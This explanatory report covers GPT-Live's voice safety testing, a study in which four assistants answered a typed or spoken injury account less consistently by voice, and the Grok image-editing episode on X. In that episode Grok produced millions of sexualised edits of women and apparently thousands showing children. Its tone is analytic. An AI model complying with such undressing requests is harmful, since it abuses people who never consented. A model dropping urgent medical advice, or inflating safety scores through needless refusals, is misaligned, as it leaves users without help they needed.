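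The real recordings come only from people who chose to share their conversations, so they may underrepresent users who have grown attached to the voice or who talk to it about suicide.

OpenAI made both sets deliberately difficult, so neither shows how often GPT-Live gives unsafe replies in everyday use. In a safety document for GPT-5.1, an earlier text model, OpenAI explains that such tests come closer to a worst case, while measurements of live use show how common a problem is and whether it is changing. The company has promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance for GPT-Live. Unlike the GPT-4o card, the July card has no score for needless refusals. A model can raise its safety score by refusing more, and the two tables don't show whether GPT-Live did so.

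The scores can't isolate the effect of the full-duplex design either. Advanced Voice Mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, as the software developer Willison (2026) points out, so GPT-Live also benefits from later advances in training.

### What a transcript leaves out

For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the recordings, generated the model's responses and evaluated them for safety. It is unclear whether the model received the recordings or only the transcripts. OpenAI calls the tests "audio-native" in its launch post, which suggests the model received the recordings. If it received only text, the test would reveal little about how it handles a trembling voice or street noise.

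A transcript leaves out some of what a caller communicates by voice. It may not show that someone who says "I'm fine" is sobbing, or that a question about alcohol comes from someone who sounds like a child. A grader that reads only the transcript might therefore approve a reply that a human listener would find careless.

Transcripts also lose information about the model's side of the call. GPT-Live can say "yeah" to show that it is listening, but a caller who has just said that everyone is plotting against them may take it as agreement. A transcript may record the word but not its tone, or whether it came before or after the crucial phrase. For GPT-4o, OpenAI generally graded only the words, and it warned that this could miss sound effects, background noise and an unexpected voice in the model's audio. It used separate audio classifiers for some of these.

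In 2024, OpenAI noted that synthetic speech used as test input might not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real calls. The real recordings used for GPT-Live should help, if the model received them as audio. A fuller test would also have people listen to both sides of the call, with the original timing, and grade what they hear.

### Delegation and the cybersecurity judgement

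When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live delegates the task to another model while it keeps the conversation going. At launch that model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI planned to replace it as newer ones came out.

Delegation brings a text model back into a spoken conversation. If a caller asks for a summary of a hotel's cancellation rules, GPT-Live can keep talking while GPT-5.5 looks them up, and the result comes back before GPT-Live speaks about it. GPT-5.5's safety training and safeguards apply to the work it does, so OpenAI can check the difficult part of a request without leaving the caller in silence.

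The arrangement has two weak points. GPT-Live chooses which requests to pass on, so anything it answers alone depends on its own training and the live checks. The other model may also lack information that was obvious in the call, such as the caller's distress, unless GPT-Live or the surrounding software includes it. OpenAI ran its published safety tests with delegation switched on, as in the real product, so the scores apply to the two models together and may change when OpenAI replaces either one.

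Before the launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assessed the two voice models under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for the most severe risks. The group concluded that neither could plausibly reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement when working without delegation. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

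OpenAI's reasoning about cybersecurity depends on what the voice models can do as well as what they know. They can't run code, and they have little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. A hacker usually has to run a program, read the error and try something else many times. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking ability in 2024, it gave the model a set of security tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. A model that can only talk may explain an attack, but someone else has to carry it out.

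This judgement depends on the product. Letting the same voice model run code would not add to its knowledge of hacking, but it would allow the model to test its suggestions. OpenAI therefore promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. Thurrott (2026) reported that GPT-Live did not support connected apps or plugins at launch either.

### Developers get the voice

Two months later, OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 available to other companies. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers choose the tools and the model that do the work behind the voice, and the model can be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or one from another company. Even if delegated work has the safeguards of the underlying model, those safeguards can therefore differ between products, and a developer may have chosen a model with weaker ones.

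The announcement includes sample code that connects GPT-Live to the coding agent Codex. A caller asks about a software project, Codex reads the files and writes an answer, and the application returns it in a form short enough to speak. The sample turns approval prompts off, so the protection comes from restricting Codex to reading files. A developer who lifted that restriction without turning the prompts back on could use the same voice model to build a product in which a misheard sentence changes files.

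The API also supplies transcripts of the caller's speech and the text of the model's replies, and it can mark where turns begin and end. Developers can use these for their own checks and logs, but a check that waits for the end of a turn somewhat reduces the speed they chose the model for.

Developers can also use GPT-Live for telephone calls, such as restaurant bookings and customer support. Callers on an ordinary phone line have no screen to show them a helpline number, and a restaurant's booking line has no link to ChatGPT's parental controls, so developers have to provide their own versions of these protections where callers need them. ChatGPT users choose from nine preset voices, but businesses can apply for custom ones. OpenAI limits who is eligible, so protection against voice imitation now depends partly on how well it reviews applicants.

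Since 31 July, OpenAI has put a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, in supported audio from GPT-Live. Anyone can check a supported audio file with the company's public tool, even after the audio has left the product. This could help a journalist check a suspicious recording, but it is much less useful to someone who answers a scam call and has to decide on the spot whether to believe it.

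OpenAI has kept changing the product. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reported another set of improvements on 23 September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1. The July scores may not hold for the newer version.

Most of the other evidence on GPT-Live concerns how well it converses. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. On Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a model handles pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, OpenAI reported a score 30 percentage points above that of its GPT-Realtime-2.1 voice model. Willison used GPT-Live for a few weeks before its release and found it very impressive. None of this measures safety, and the safety scores in the July card are OpenAI's own. An outside tester could provide some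 of the missing independent evidence with fairly simple equipment. The tester could play the same recorded requests to the assistant many times, with and without background noise, and time how long the voice continues before a check stops it.

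## The same message typed and spoken: how protection and effects on users differ

In July 2026, outside researchers gave four AI assistants the same account of an injury, sometimes typed and sometimes spoken. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that all four text apps told the user to get medical care every time, while the voice apps did so less often.

### One injury, three ways to reach the model

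The account is about 120 words long and includes swearing and a mention of crying. The speaker quarrelled with someone who had used their perfume without permission. The speaker made the first physical contact, then fell down some stairs, bumping their forehead and scraping an elbow. The account leaves out how bad the injury is and how the two people know each other. British clinical guidance encourages anyone with concerns after a head injury to get medical advice immediately, however mild the injury, so an assistant has good reason to recommend it here.

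Lee and colleagues tested versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They collected 30 replies from each model's text app, voice app and API, 360 in all. The text apps received the written account, the voice apps received recordings by ten speakers, and the APIs received recordings by two. Two researchers coded every reply for five behaviours, and another coded a random one-third of the replies.

Each cell gives the number of replies out of 30 that contained the behaviour, in the order text app, voice app, API.

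| Behaviour | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical care | 30 / 25 / 30 | 30 / 25 / 30 | 30 / 21 / 30 | 30 / 10 / 30 |
| Asks whether the user is safe or hurt | 23 / 22 / 0 | 28 / 8 / 0 | 4 / 15 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 0 |
| Expresses sympathy | 30 / 28 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 | 17 / 22 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 |
| Blames the other person | 21 / 5 / 26 | 29 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 2 / 0 | 30 / 5 / 6 |
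| Advises keeping away from the other person | 3 / 3 / 22 | 26 / 1 / 0 | 23 / 11 / 0 | 21 / 1 / 10 |

A higher number isn't always better, because telling someone to avoid a person who may be their sister, based on one angry account, could be presumptuous. The medical row is the easiest to judge, and all four voice apps did worse on it than the text apps. All four also blamed the other person less often by voice, but GPT and Grok asked about the user's safety more often by voice than in text.

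### Does length explain the missing advice?

Replies were much shorter in the voice apps than in the text apps. The median fell from 404 words to 44 for Gemini, from 388 to 42 for Grok, and from 217 to 76 for Claude. There is good reason to keep spoken replies short, since at 2.5 words a second, 404 words would take more than two and a half minutes to hear. Perhaps the advice was left out, along with other content, to keep the replies short.

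Lee and colleagues think reply length can't fully explain why fewer replies contained medical advice by voice than in text. GPT's median reply was almost as long by voice (113 words) as in text (118), yet the number of replies with medical advice fell from 30 to 21. Gemini's median reply was 45 words through the API and 44 in the voice app, and the number with medical advice fell from 30 to 25.

The GPT comparison is weaker than it looks because the median combines two quite different kinds of voice reply. The 21 voice replies that recommended medical care had a median of 140 words, and the nine that didn't had a median of 26. GPT's shortest text reply was 95 words, so the advice was missing mainly from voice replies far shorter than any text reply. The comparison shows that GPT's voice app allows long replies, but it doesn't rule out length as a factor in the omissions.

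The Gemini results are better evidence that a short reply can include the advice. All 30 API replies included it, and the shortest was 25 words, while the voice replies without it had a median of 34 words. However, the API ran a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which might explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that companies may optimise voice replies more for fluent conversation, which would change what a model says in a reply of the same length. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

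### How far 30 replies can go

GPT gave the advice in 21 of 30 voice replies, or 70%, but another 30 replies might give a somewhat different figure. Lee and colleagues express this uncertainty with 95% Wilson intervals. For a share p of n replies, with z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 30, the centre is 0.677 and the margin is 0.156, so the interval runs from about 52% to 83%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from about 89% to 100%. A simpler formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, which 30 replies can't justify.

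The two intervals don't overlap. If GPT's text and voice apps gave the advice equally often, a gap this large would appear about once in 500 experiments. For Claude and Gemini, with 25 out of 30, a gap as large as theirs would appear about once in 19, so neither result is very convincing alone. Grok's gap is far too large to be chance.

This arithmetic covers only the variation between replies to one story. An assistant that doesn't mention a doctor after a fall might respond well to chest pain, or much worse to an overdose, and we couldn't find out by collecting more replies to the perfume story.

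The test also ended after one turn, which may put voice at a disadvantage. People on a call expect short replies, so an assistant could ask about the injury first and recommend a doctor ten seconds later. Claude, Gemini and GPT asked questions in enough voice replies that every reply without medical advice could have included one, but the published totals don't show whether they did. Follow-up questions can't explain Grok's result, because 20 of its 30 voice replies lacked the advice and only four of the 30 asked a question, so at least 16 did neither.

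The coding also hides some differences. One of Claude's published voice replies counts as medical advice because it calls the injuries concerning. The coding rule requires telling the user to see a doctor, but this reply only asks whether they might need one, so stricter coding might lower Claude's 25. The table also counts GPT's published text and voice replies equally, although the text reply told the user to call the emergency number now and the voice reply recommended seeing a doctor that day.

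The API results are harder to interpret. None of the 120 API replies asked whether the user was safe, but for Gemini, GPT and Grok, the API and app models were different. Claude Sonnet 5 was used in all three conditions, but its API doesn't accept audio. Lee and colleagues instead gave it a transcript with measurements of speech rate, pauses, pitch and loudness, which may have looked more like a document to analyse than a person asking for help. A length limit also cut off eight of GPT's API replies, perhaps before a closing question, but the other 22 were complete and had none either.

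The API calls had no system prompt, whereas consumer apps usually include one. That may be why Claude asked about safety in more than 20 app replies in each format but never through the API. This explanation fits Anthropic's finding that its models handle self-harm conversations much better with the claude.ai system prompt.

The comparison between the text and voice apps is cleaner because Lee and colleagues report the same model for both of a company's apps. A company may still give its voice app different instructions. The researchers also collected GPT's replies through Work, a ChatGPT interface for tasks, instead of the ordinary chat. They identify the model as GPT 5.6 Terra and don't mention GPT-Live, which came out nine days before the tests began, so these results shouldn't be taken as a score for GPT-Live.

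The study is still good evidence that a perfect result in a text app doesn't guarantee one in the voice app, but it is much weaker evidence about why the results differ. To find the cause, researchers would need to give one model the same instructions in text and voice, use many stories with different injuries, and let each conversation run for several turns.

### A month of ChatGPT by voice or text

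A tester can spot missing medical advice in a single reply, but emotional reliance develops over weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied it in a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the trial in March of that year. The trial recruited 2,539 people and paid those who completed it $100. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished.

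The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a "neutral" voice with a professional and distant manner, or an "engaging" voice that was livelier than ChatGPT's default. Within each of these conditions, some participants received personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as budgeting, and the rest chose their own. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based predecessor of GPT-Live. People in the voice groups could also type, which may have blurred the differences.

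Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

The results changed between versions of the report. In the original analysis, summarised in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), people who used ChatGPT with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and showed less problematic use than people who used text for the same amount of time. With longer use, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less contact with other people than text.

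The revised report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of modality or topic on any of the four outcomes. This replaces the earlier finding that voice was better.

Comparing people who spent equal time with ChatGPT can also hide the effect we want to know about. If an engaging voice leads someone to talk for ten minutes instead of five, and the extra time makes them more dependent, the comparison would leave out that added dependence.

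Time spent with the chatbot mattered more than modality. Most participants aimed for the required total of 140 minutes, but a small group went far beyond it. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. In the original analysis, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. That fits the worry that a friendly voice keeps some people talking, but the extra time was not randomly assigned, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked more because of it.

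On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks, but they also had less contact with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Voice and text may also have different effects even though the trial found no significant difference between them. Participants used ChatGPT for only five minutes a day, and harm to a few people could easily be hidden in an average over about 330 people per modality.

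### Who becomes reliant

Voice seems riskier than text in ChatGPT's usage data. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 398,707 conversations from late 2024 to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or a request for emotional support. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

The trial suggests that much of this gap comes from who chooses voice and what they use it for. When the researchers assigned people to text or voice, ChatGPT's messages showed more emotional cues in text than with either voice. Even on the platform, the older cascade version of ChatGPT Voice triggered the classifiers slightly more often than the more natural Advanced Voice Mode. People had only just started to use the newer mode, so this difference may not have lasted.

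Emotional use was also very uneven. Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a few triggered it in more than half. An average across all users could therefore hide a small group who became very attached. OpenAI's later score for emotional reliance in GPT-Live wouldn't reveal such a group either, because it measures the model's replies and doesn't track users.

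*Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes the move from text to voice as a "discontinuous jump in risk". It cites research in which synthetic speech seemed more like a person than text did, even when listeners knew it was artificial. It also cites an experiment by Voorveld and colleagues in which spoken replies were more persuasive than equivalent text. These findings are good reasons to study voice carefully, but the 28-day trial found no such jump in loneliness or dependence.

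The newer studies concern chatbots in general more than voice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed the same 981 participants for a new outcome, whom people would prefer to talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations shifted that preference from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The data come from the same trial, so this isn't an independent replication.

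Shi and colleagues also ran three new studies with 1,951 people. In two of them, participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random, and the two exchanged text messages for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, but talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had originally chosen it. A chatbot can therefore change where people look for support even without a voice.

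That change could matter if human company eases loneliness better than a chatbot does. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The study suggests that someone who talks to a chatbot instead of a classmate may miss out on that benefit, but it doesn't show that the chatbot did harm.

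A longer study found some evidence that emotional isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year, 404 Media reported. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later. The study is more informative than a single survey because it tracked the order of events, but something else, such as a break-up, could still have caused both.

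None of these newer results compares voice with text. The randomised evidence comparing them still comes mainly from the 2025 trial, in which nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Someone who has chosen to talk to GPT-Live every evening for a year may respond quite differently.

### The case for voice, and how to test it in health care

Lee and colleagues point out that an injured person may be unable to type. GPT's text app recommended a doctor 30 times out of 30, but that doesn't help someone who can't type because of a broken wrist. A voice app that does so 21 times out of 30 is worse than it should be, but still better than no help. The same is true for people who can't see a screen well or have trouble reading and writing.

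People can also say more when they speak than when they type. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared AI-run survey interviews by voice and by text. Spoken answers were much longer and came faster, while typed answers got shorter as the interview went on, apparently because people grew tired. A patient who says more gives an assistant more information, although describing symptoms while in pain is harder than answering a survey. Offering only voice is still risky, according to the study, because not everyone is comfortable with it. Ideally, people could switch between voice and text, for example by describing an injury aloud and then reading the clinic's address on the screen.

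In health care, a fault anywhere in the conversation can cause harm. If a patient says "fifteen milligrams" and the software transcribes it as "fifty", the model can reason correctly and still give advice about the wrong dose. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper by developers of a clinical voice system, reports that many apparent reasoning errors begin in earlier steps such as speech recognition. Tests that use clean typed questions would miss these errors. The developers also argue that health care can't rely on a single language model and needs independent checks. They have a commercial interest in such a system, but the dosage example shows why the argument makes sense.

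The testing a voice agent needs depends on its task. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* calls for randomised trials before voice agents recommend treatment, and describes usability tests and studies in ordinary practice as more suitable for paperwork and general health education. It also recommends testing across diverse populations, because a system that works for one group of patients may not work for another.

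*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, October 2026) proposes testing everything from the patient's first words to what the patient does afterwards. For the person who fell down the stairs, testers would check whether the system picks out the head injury through the crying and keeps the intended meaning. The advice would have to suit local medical care, and the system would have to recognise danger and pass the call to a human who can respond. Testers would also check whether the caller understood the spoken advice and could act on it, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure. The proposal's last part, governance, covers all these steps.

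Hussein proposes that, before testing, the people responsible for a system specify its purpose and clinicians decide which failures are critical, rather than setting one pass mark for every product. The proposal's safety gates are "non-compensatory", meaning that good results elsewhere can't make up for a critical failure. In a hypothetical Somali-language follow-up call after surgery, one missed warning sign could block the system's release despite a good average score.

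Grok's voice mode expressed sympathy in all 30 replies but recommended medical care in only 10. Averaging the two rates would give 67%, whereas a gate for medical advice would block the product regardless of how sympathetic it sounded. A gate can also be too strict, since blocking an imperfect system may leave some patients with no service in their language. Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal, and its effect on patients will remain unknown until researchers try it with real users, clinicians and health services.

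## A one-click image editing button on X

The voice tests concerned risks to the person using the assistant, but an image editor can harm people who have never used it. This happened on a large scale around New Year 2026 on X (formerly Twitter), when users told Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in other people's photos. xAI also owned X, so one company controlled the model, the editing button and the network where the results spread.

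### Two ways to edit a stranger's photo

X added the button to its website in late December 2025. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes an "Edit Image" icon that appeared in the bottom right corner of an image in a post when a user moved the mouse over it. Clicking the icon opened the image with a text box underneath, where the user typed the change they wanted. Grok returned a new version within seconds. People still had to type a request, but they no longer had to save the photo, open another program and upload it.

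The button worked on any public image, no matter who had posted it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the edited images appeared as replies, and that X neither notified the original poster nor let anyone opt out. A second button turned a photo into a six-second video with sound.

According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), X's mobile app had let users edit other people's photos with Grok since at least April 2025, but only through a menu that opened when they pressed and held an image. That made the feature easy to miss, and Roboin expected the new button to attract more users.

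Anyone could also ask Grok publicly, by replying to a photo, mentioning Grok's account on X and adding "put her in a bikini". The account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman, her followers and strangers could all see it. This method didn't need the new button either. According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report in May 2025 showed Grok answering "remove her clothes" in public replies, and Grok then began to refuse similar requests.

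### From Christmas to the January block

Musk encouraged people to try the editor on 25 December. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

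*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that on Friday 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. By then a post from the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A few days later, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour over 24 hours that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

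X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users on 8 January (some reports give the 9th), which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). X also promised to block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal.

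The block came two weeks after Musk's bikini picture. By then, Grok had already posted millions of images.

### How many images, and of what

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million or so that Grok created between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI classifier, it found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. To estimate the totals, CCDH multiplied the share in the sample by the number of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, which imply a more exact total of 4.62 million:

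12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images that appear to show children

Relative to its size, the second estimate has a much larger sampling error than the first. The 95% interval for all sexualised images is about 30,000 either side of 3 million. For images of children, the Wilson formula gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither interval accounts for the classifier's mistakes, which could add a larger error.

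CCDH defined sexualized images as photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't take the prompts into account, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and pictures that Grok generated entirely from text. It would also include an image of a woman who had asked to see herself in a swimsuit. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH didn't say how many images lacked the consent of the person pictured, so 3 million is not an estimate of non-consensual images.

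Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. That comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images from the full nine-day period, if the first and last days were similar to the week in between.

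*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the French nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the surge. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Bouchaud says the collection is not exhaustive and doesn't extrapolate from it.

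About 2% of the images in that collection showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Many of these were harmless, but Bouchaud checked them individually and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of the same size. At Bouchaud's rate, CCDH's 4.62 million images would include about 7,000 such images instead of 23,300. The rates may differ because of the different dates, definitions or ways of collecting images. Either way, Grok probably produced thousands of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

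A much smaller study by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin provides better evidence about consent. According to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is too small to give a reliable share for millions of images, but it suggests that most of the trend doesn't come from people asking for pictures of themselves.

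All three large counts cover images that the Grok account posted in public. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes CCDH's sample this way, and Conger and colleagues also counted Grok's posts. The counts probably missed images that people made with the edit button and kept to themselves, or made in Grok's separate app, so they measure Grok's public replies much better than they measure use of the button.

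### Did the interface cause the harm?

People could already make fake nudes without X. They could always download a picture and upload it to an image generator, as 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) acknowledges. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X itself also went well beyond Grok. Chatbots had already made this kind of misuse easier, so any case against X's interface has to rest on what the interface added.

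The button clearly increased the scale at which sexualised images were made. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok posted far more sexualised images than that in a single day. The comparison exaggerates the difference in harm, because a video takes more work than a still image and many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis rather than nudity. But it is still good evidence that an editor inside a large social network can reach people who would never have visited such a forum.

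It is harder to tell how much of the increase the button caused. X added it around Christmas, but the main jump followed Musk's post on 31 December, though there are signs of an earlier rise. CCDH's total begins on 29 December and the Times total on 31 December. If the two counts are comparable, the difference between them is roughly the number of images Grok posted on 29 and 30 December. That would be between 120,000 and 220,000 images over the two days, a daily rate at least double that of the preceding week. The button may have contributed to that rise, perhaps by making people aware that Grok could edit photos. But people were also on holiday, and the bikini requests may already have been spreading without it.

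The public replies are more closely linked to the harm. Lawfare describes how a woman could receive a notification for every new image of her when the Grok account replied to her photo. With the button, the problem was that X didn't tell her about the edit at all. Public replies also showed other users what to ask for. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to images of women in lingerie or swimwear.

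Bouchaud describes how this could begin with an innocent request. Teenagers, mostly girls, posted photos of themselves and asked Grok to show them as ballerinas, for example. Other users then asked for sexualised versions under the same posts, and Grok complied. In a private app, those users wouldn't have seen the teenagers' photos or each other's requests. Replying to strangers this way was normal on X. Of the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok that Bouchaud collected, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under somebody else's post. These figures include ordinary questions to Grok, so they don't show how many people wanted to harass anyone.

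Grok could have prevented these images by refusing the requests. The requests were often blunt, and Grok had started to refuse similar ones after the May 2025 report, so xAI had good reason to expect them. The company had also marketed Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and in August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

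After 14 January, people could still ask Grok for edits in public, but Grok largely ignored requests for bikini edits. Most of the improvement therefore came from a new restriction rather than a change to the interface. Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Weak safeguards could therefore cause harm even without public replies, though the images had no built-in audience.

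Musk's promotion probably explains much of the timing. The daily average rose about fourteenfold after the bikini picture, and a joke from X's owner may have made such requests seem acceptable. The interface added to the effect of his promotion, because his followers saw the picture on the same network where they could immediately ask Grok for one of their own, and others could then copy them.

The evidence suggests that public replies caused much of the spread and harassment, and that weak safeguards allowed the images to be made. It doesn't show that one-click editing was the main cause. X could have measured the button's effect by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their behavior with everyone else's.

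### The controls X had, and when it used them

X could have added some useful controls without new AI. It knew which account had posted each image, whereas a chat app often can't determine where an uploaded photo came from. X could therefore have let people edit only the images they had posted themselves. A determined user could still have saved someone else's photo and reposted it, but that would have taken more work and given moderators a repost to detect.

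The table compares what X could have done at launch with what it did.

| Control | What was possible at launch | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person pictured | Asking the poster was easy, but identifying everyone in a photo was hard | Launched without consent, notices or an opt-out, then added a setting for single photos months later |
| Limit on editing other people's photos | Restrict the button to the person who posted the photo | Let users edit any public image |
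| Output check | Inspect each image before the Grok account posted it | Announced a block on revealing edits of real people on 14 January |
| Rate limit | Cap edits per user, per photo or across the network | Restricted image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January |
| Staged release | Start with a small group and watch for abuse | Turned the feature on by default |

A poster can allow edits to a photo without the consent of the person pictured. For example, a former partner can post a photo of someone and let everyone edit it. A good consent rule would therefore also need a quick way for people to object to edits of their image in photos that others posted.

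At first, users had to find their own protections. Some posted their pictures as GIFs, which didn't show the edit button, but this reduced the picture quality. Artists tried Glaze and Nightshade, which add hidden changes to pictures to interfere with AI training. These didn't help, because Grok could edit a picture without training on it. Months later, X added a setting that let people block Grok edits on a photo, according to AI Productivity. The setting was available only in the iPhone and iPad app and had to be turned on for each photo, so it mostly protected people who already knew about the problem.

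An output check would have suited this interface better than it suits live voice, because a short delay hardly matters when an account replies to a photo. A classifier can detect a bikini, though not whether the wearer agreed to the picture. But X also had the original photo and the request, so software could have checked whether Grok was removing clothes from a real person. X could then have blocked those edits without banning all beach pictures.

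The January block was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that when a reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself, Grok removed his clothes in its app, on its website and through the chatbot on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok produced sexualised images even after users said the people pictured hadn't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI images were still available on Grok's platform.

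Charging for access was a crude rate limit that reduced the total number of edits but left the feature open to anyone willing to pay. Ashley St. Clair, whose profile pictures users turned into explicit images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. "It's not effective at all," she said. An ordinary cap per user could also fail, because fifty people can each make one image of the same woman. A cap on edits per photo would have been better at stopping many users from targeting one person.

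Removing posts afterwards helped only partly. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January. Engadget reports that after X removed posts, people could still open the images through their direct web addresses.

### Investigations and the EU ban

Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok within days, and the Philippines followed the same week as X's block. The Philippines lifted its ban after xAI agreed to modify Grok for the country and remove its ability to create "pornographic content", AFP reported. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

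The public replies affected both how far the images spread and which laws applied. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, an AI image that a user shares on a social network counts as user-generated content, just like an ordinary photo. The law firm Katten says a chatbot can fall outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The same model can therefore come under different rules in different products.

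Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In February it said it would test X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

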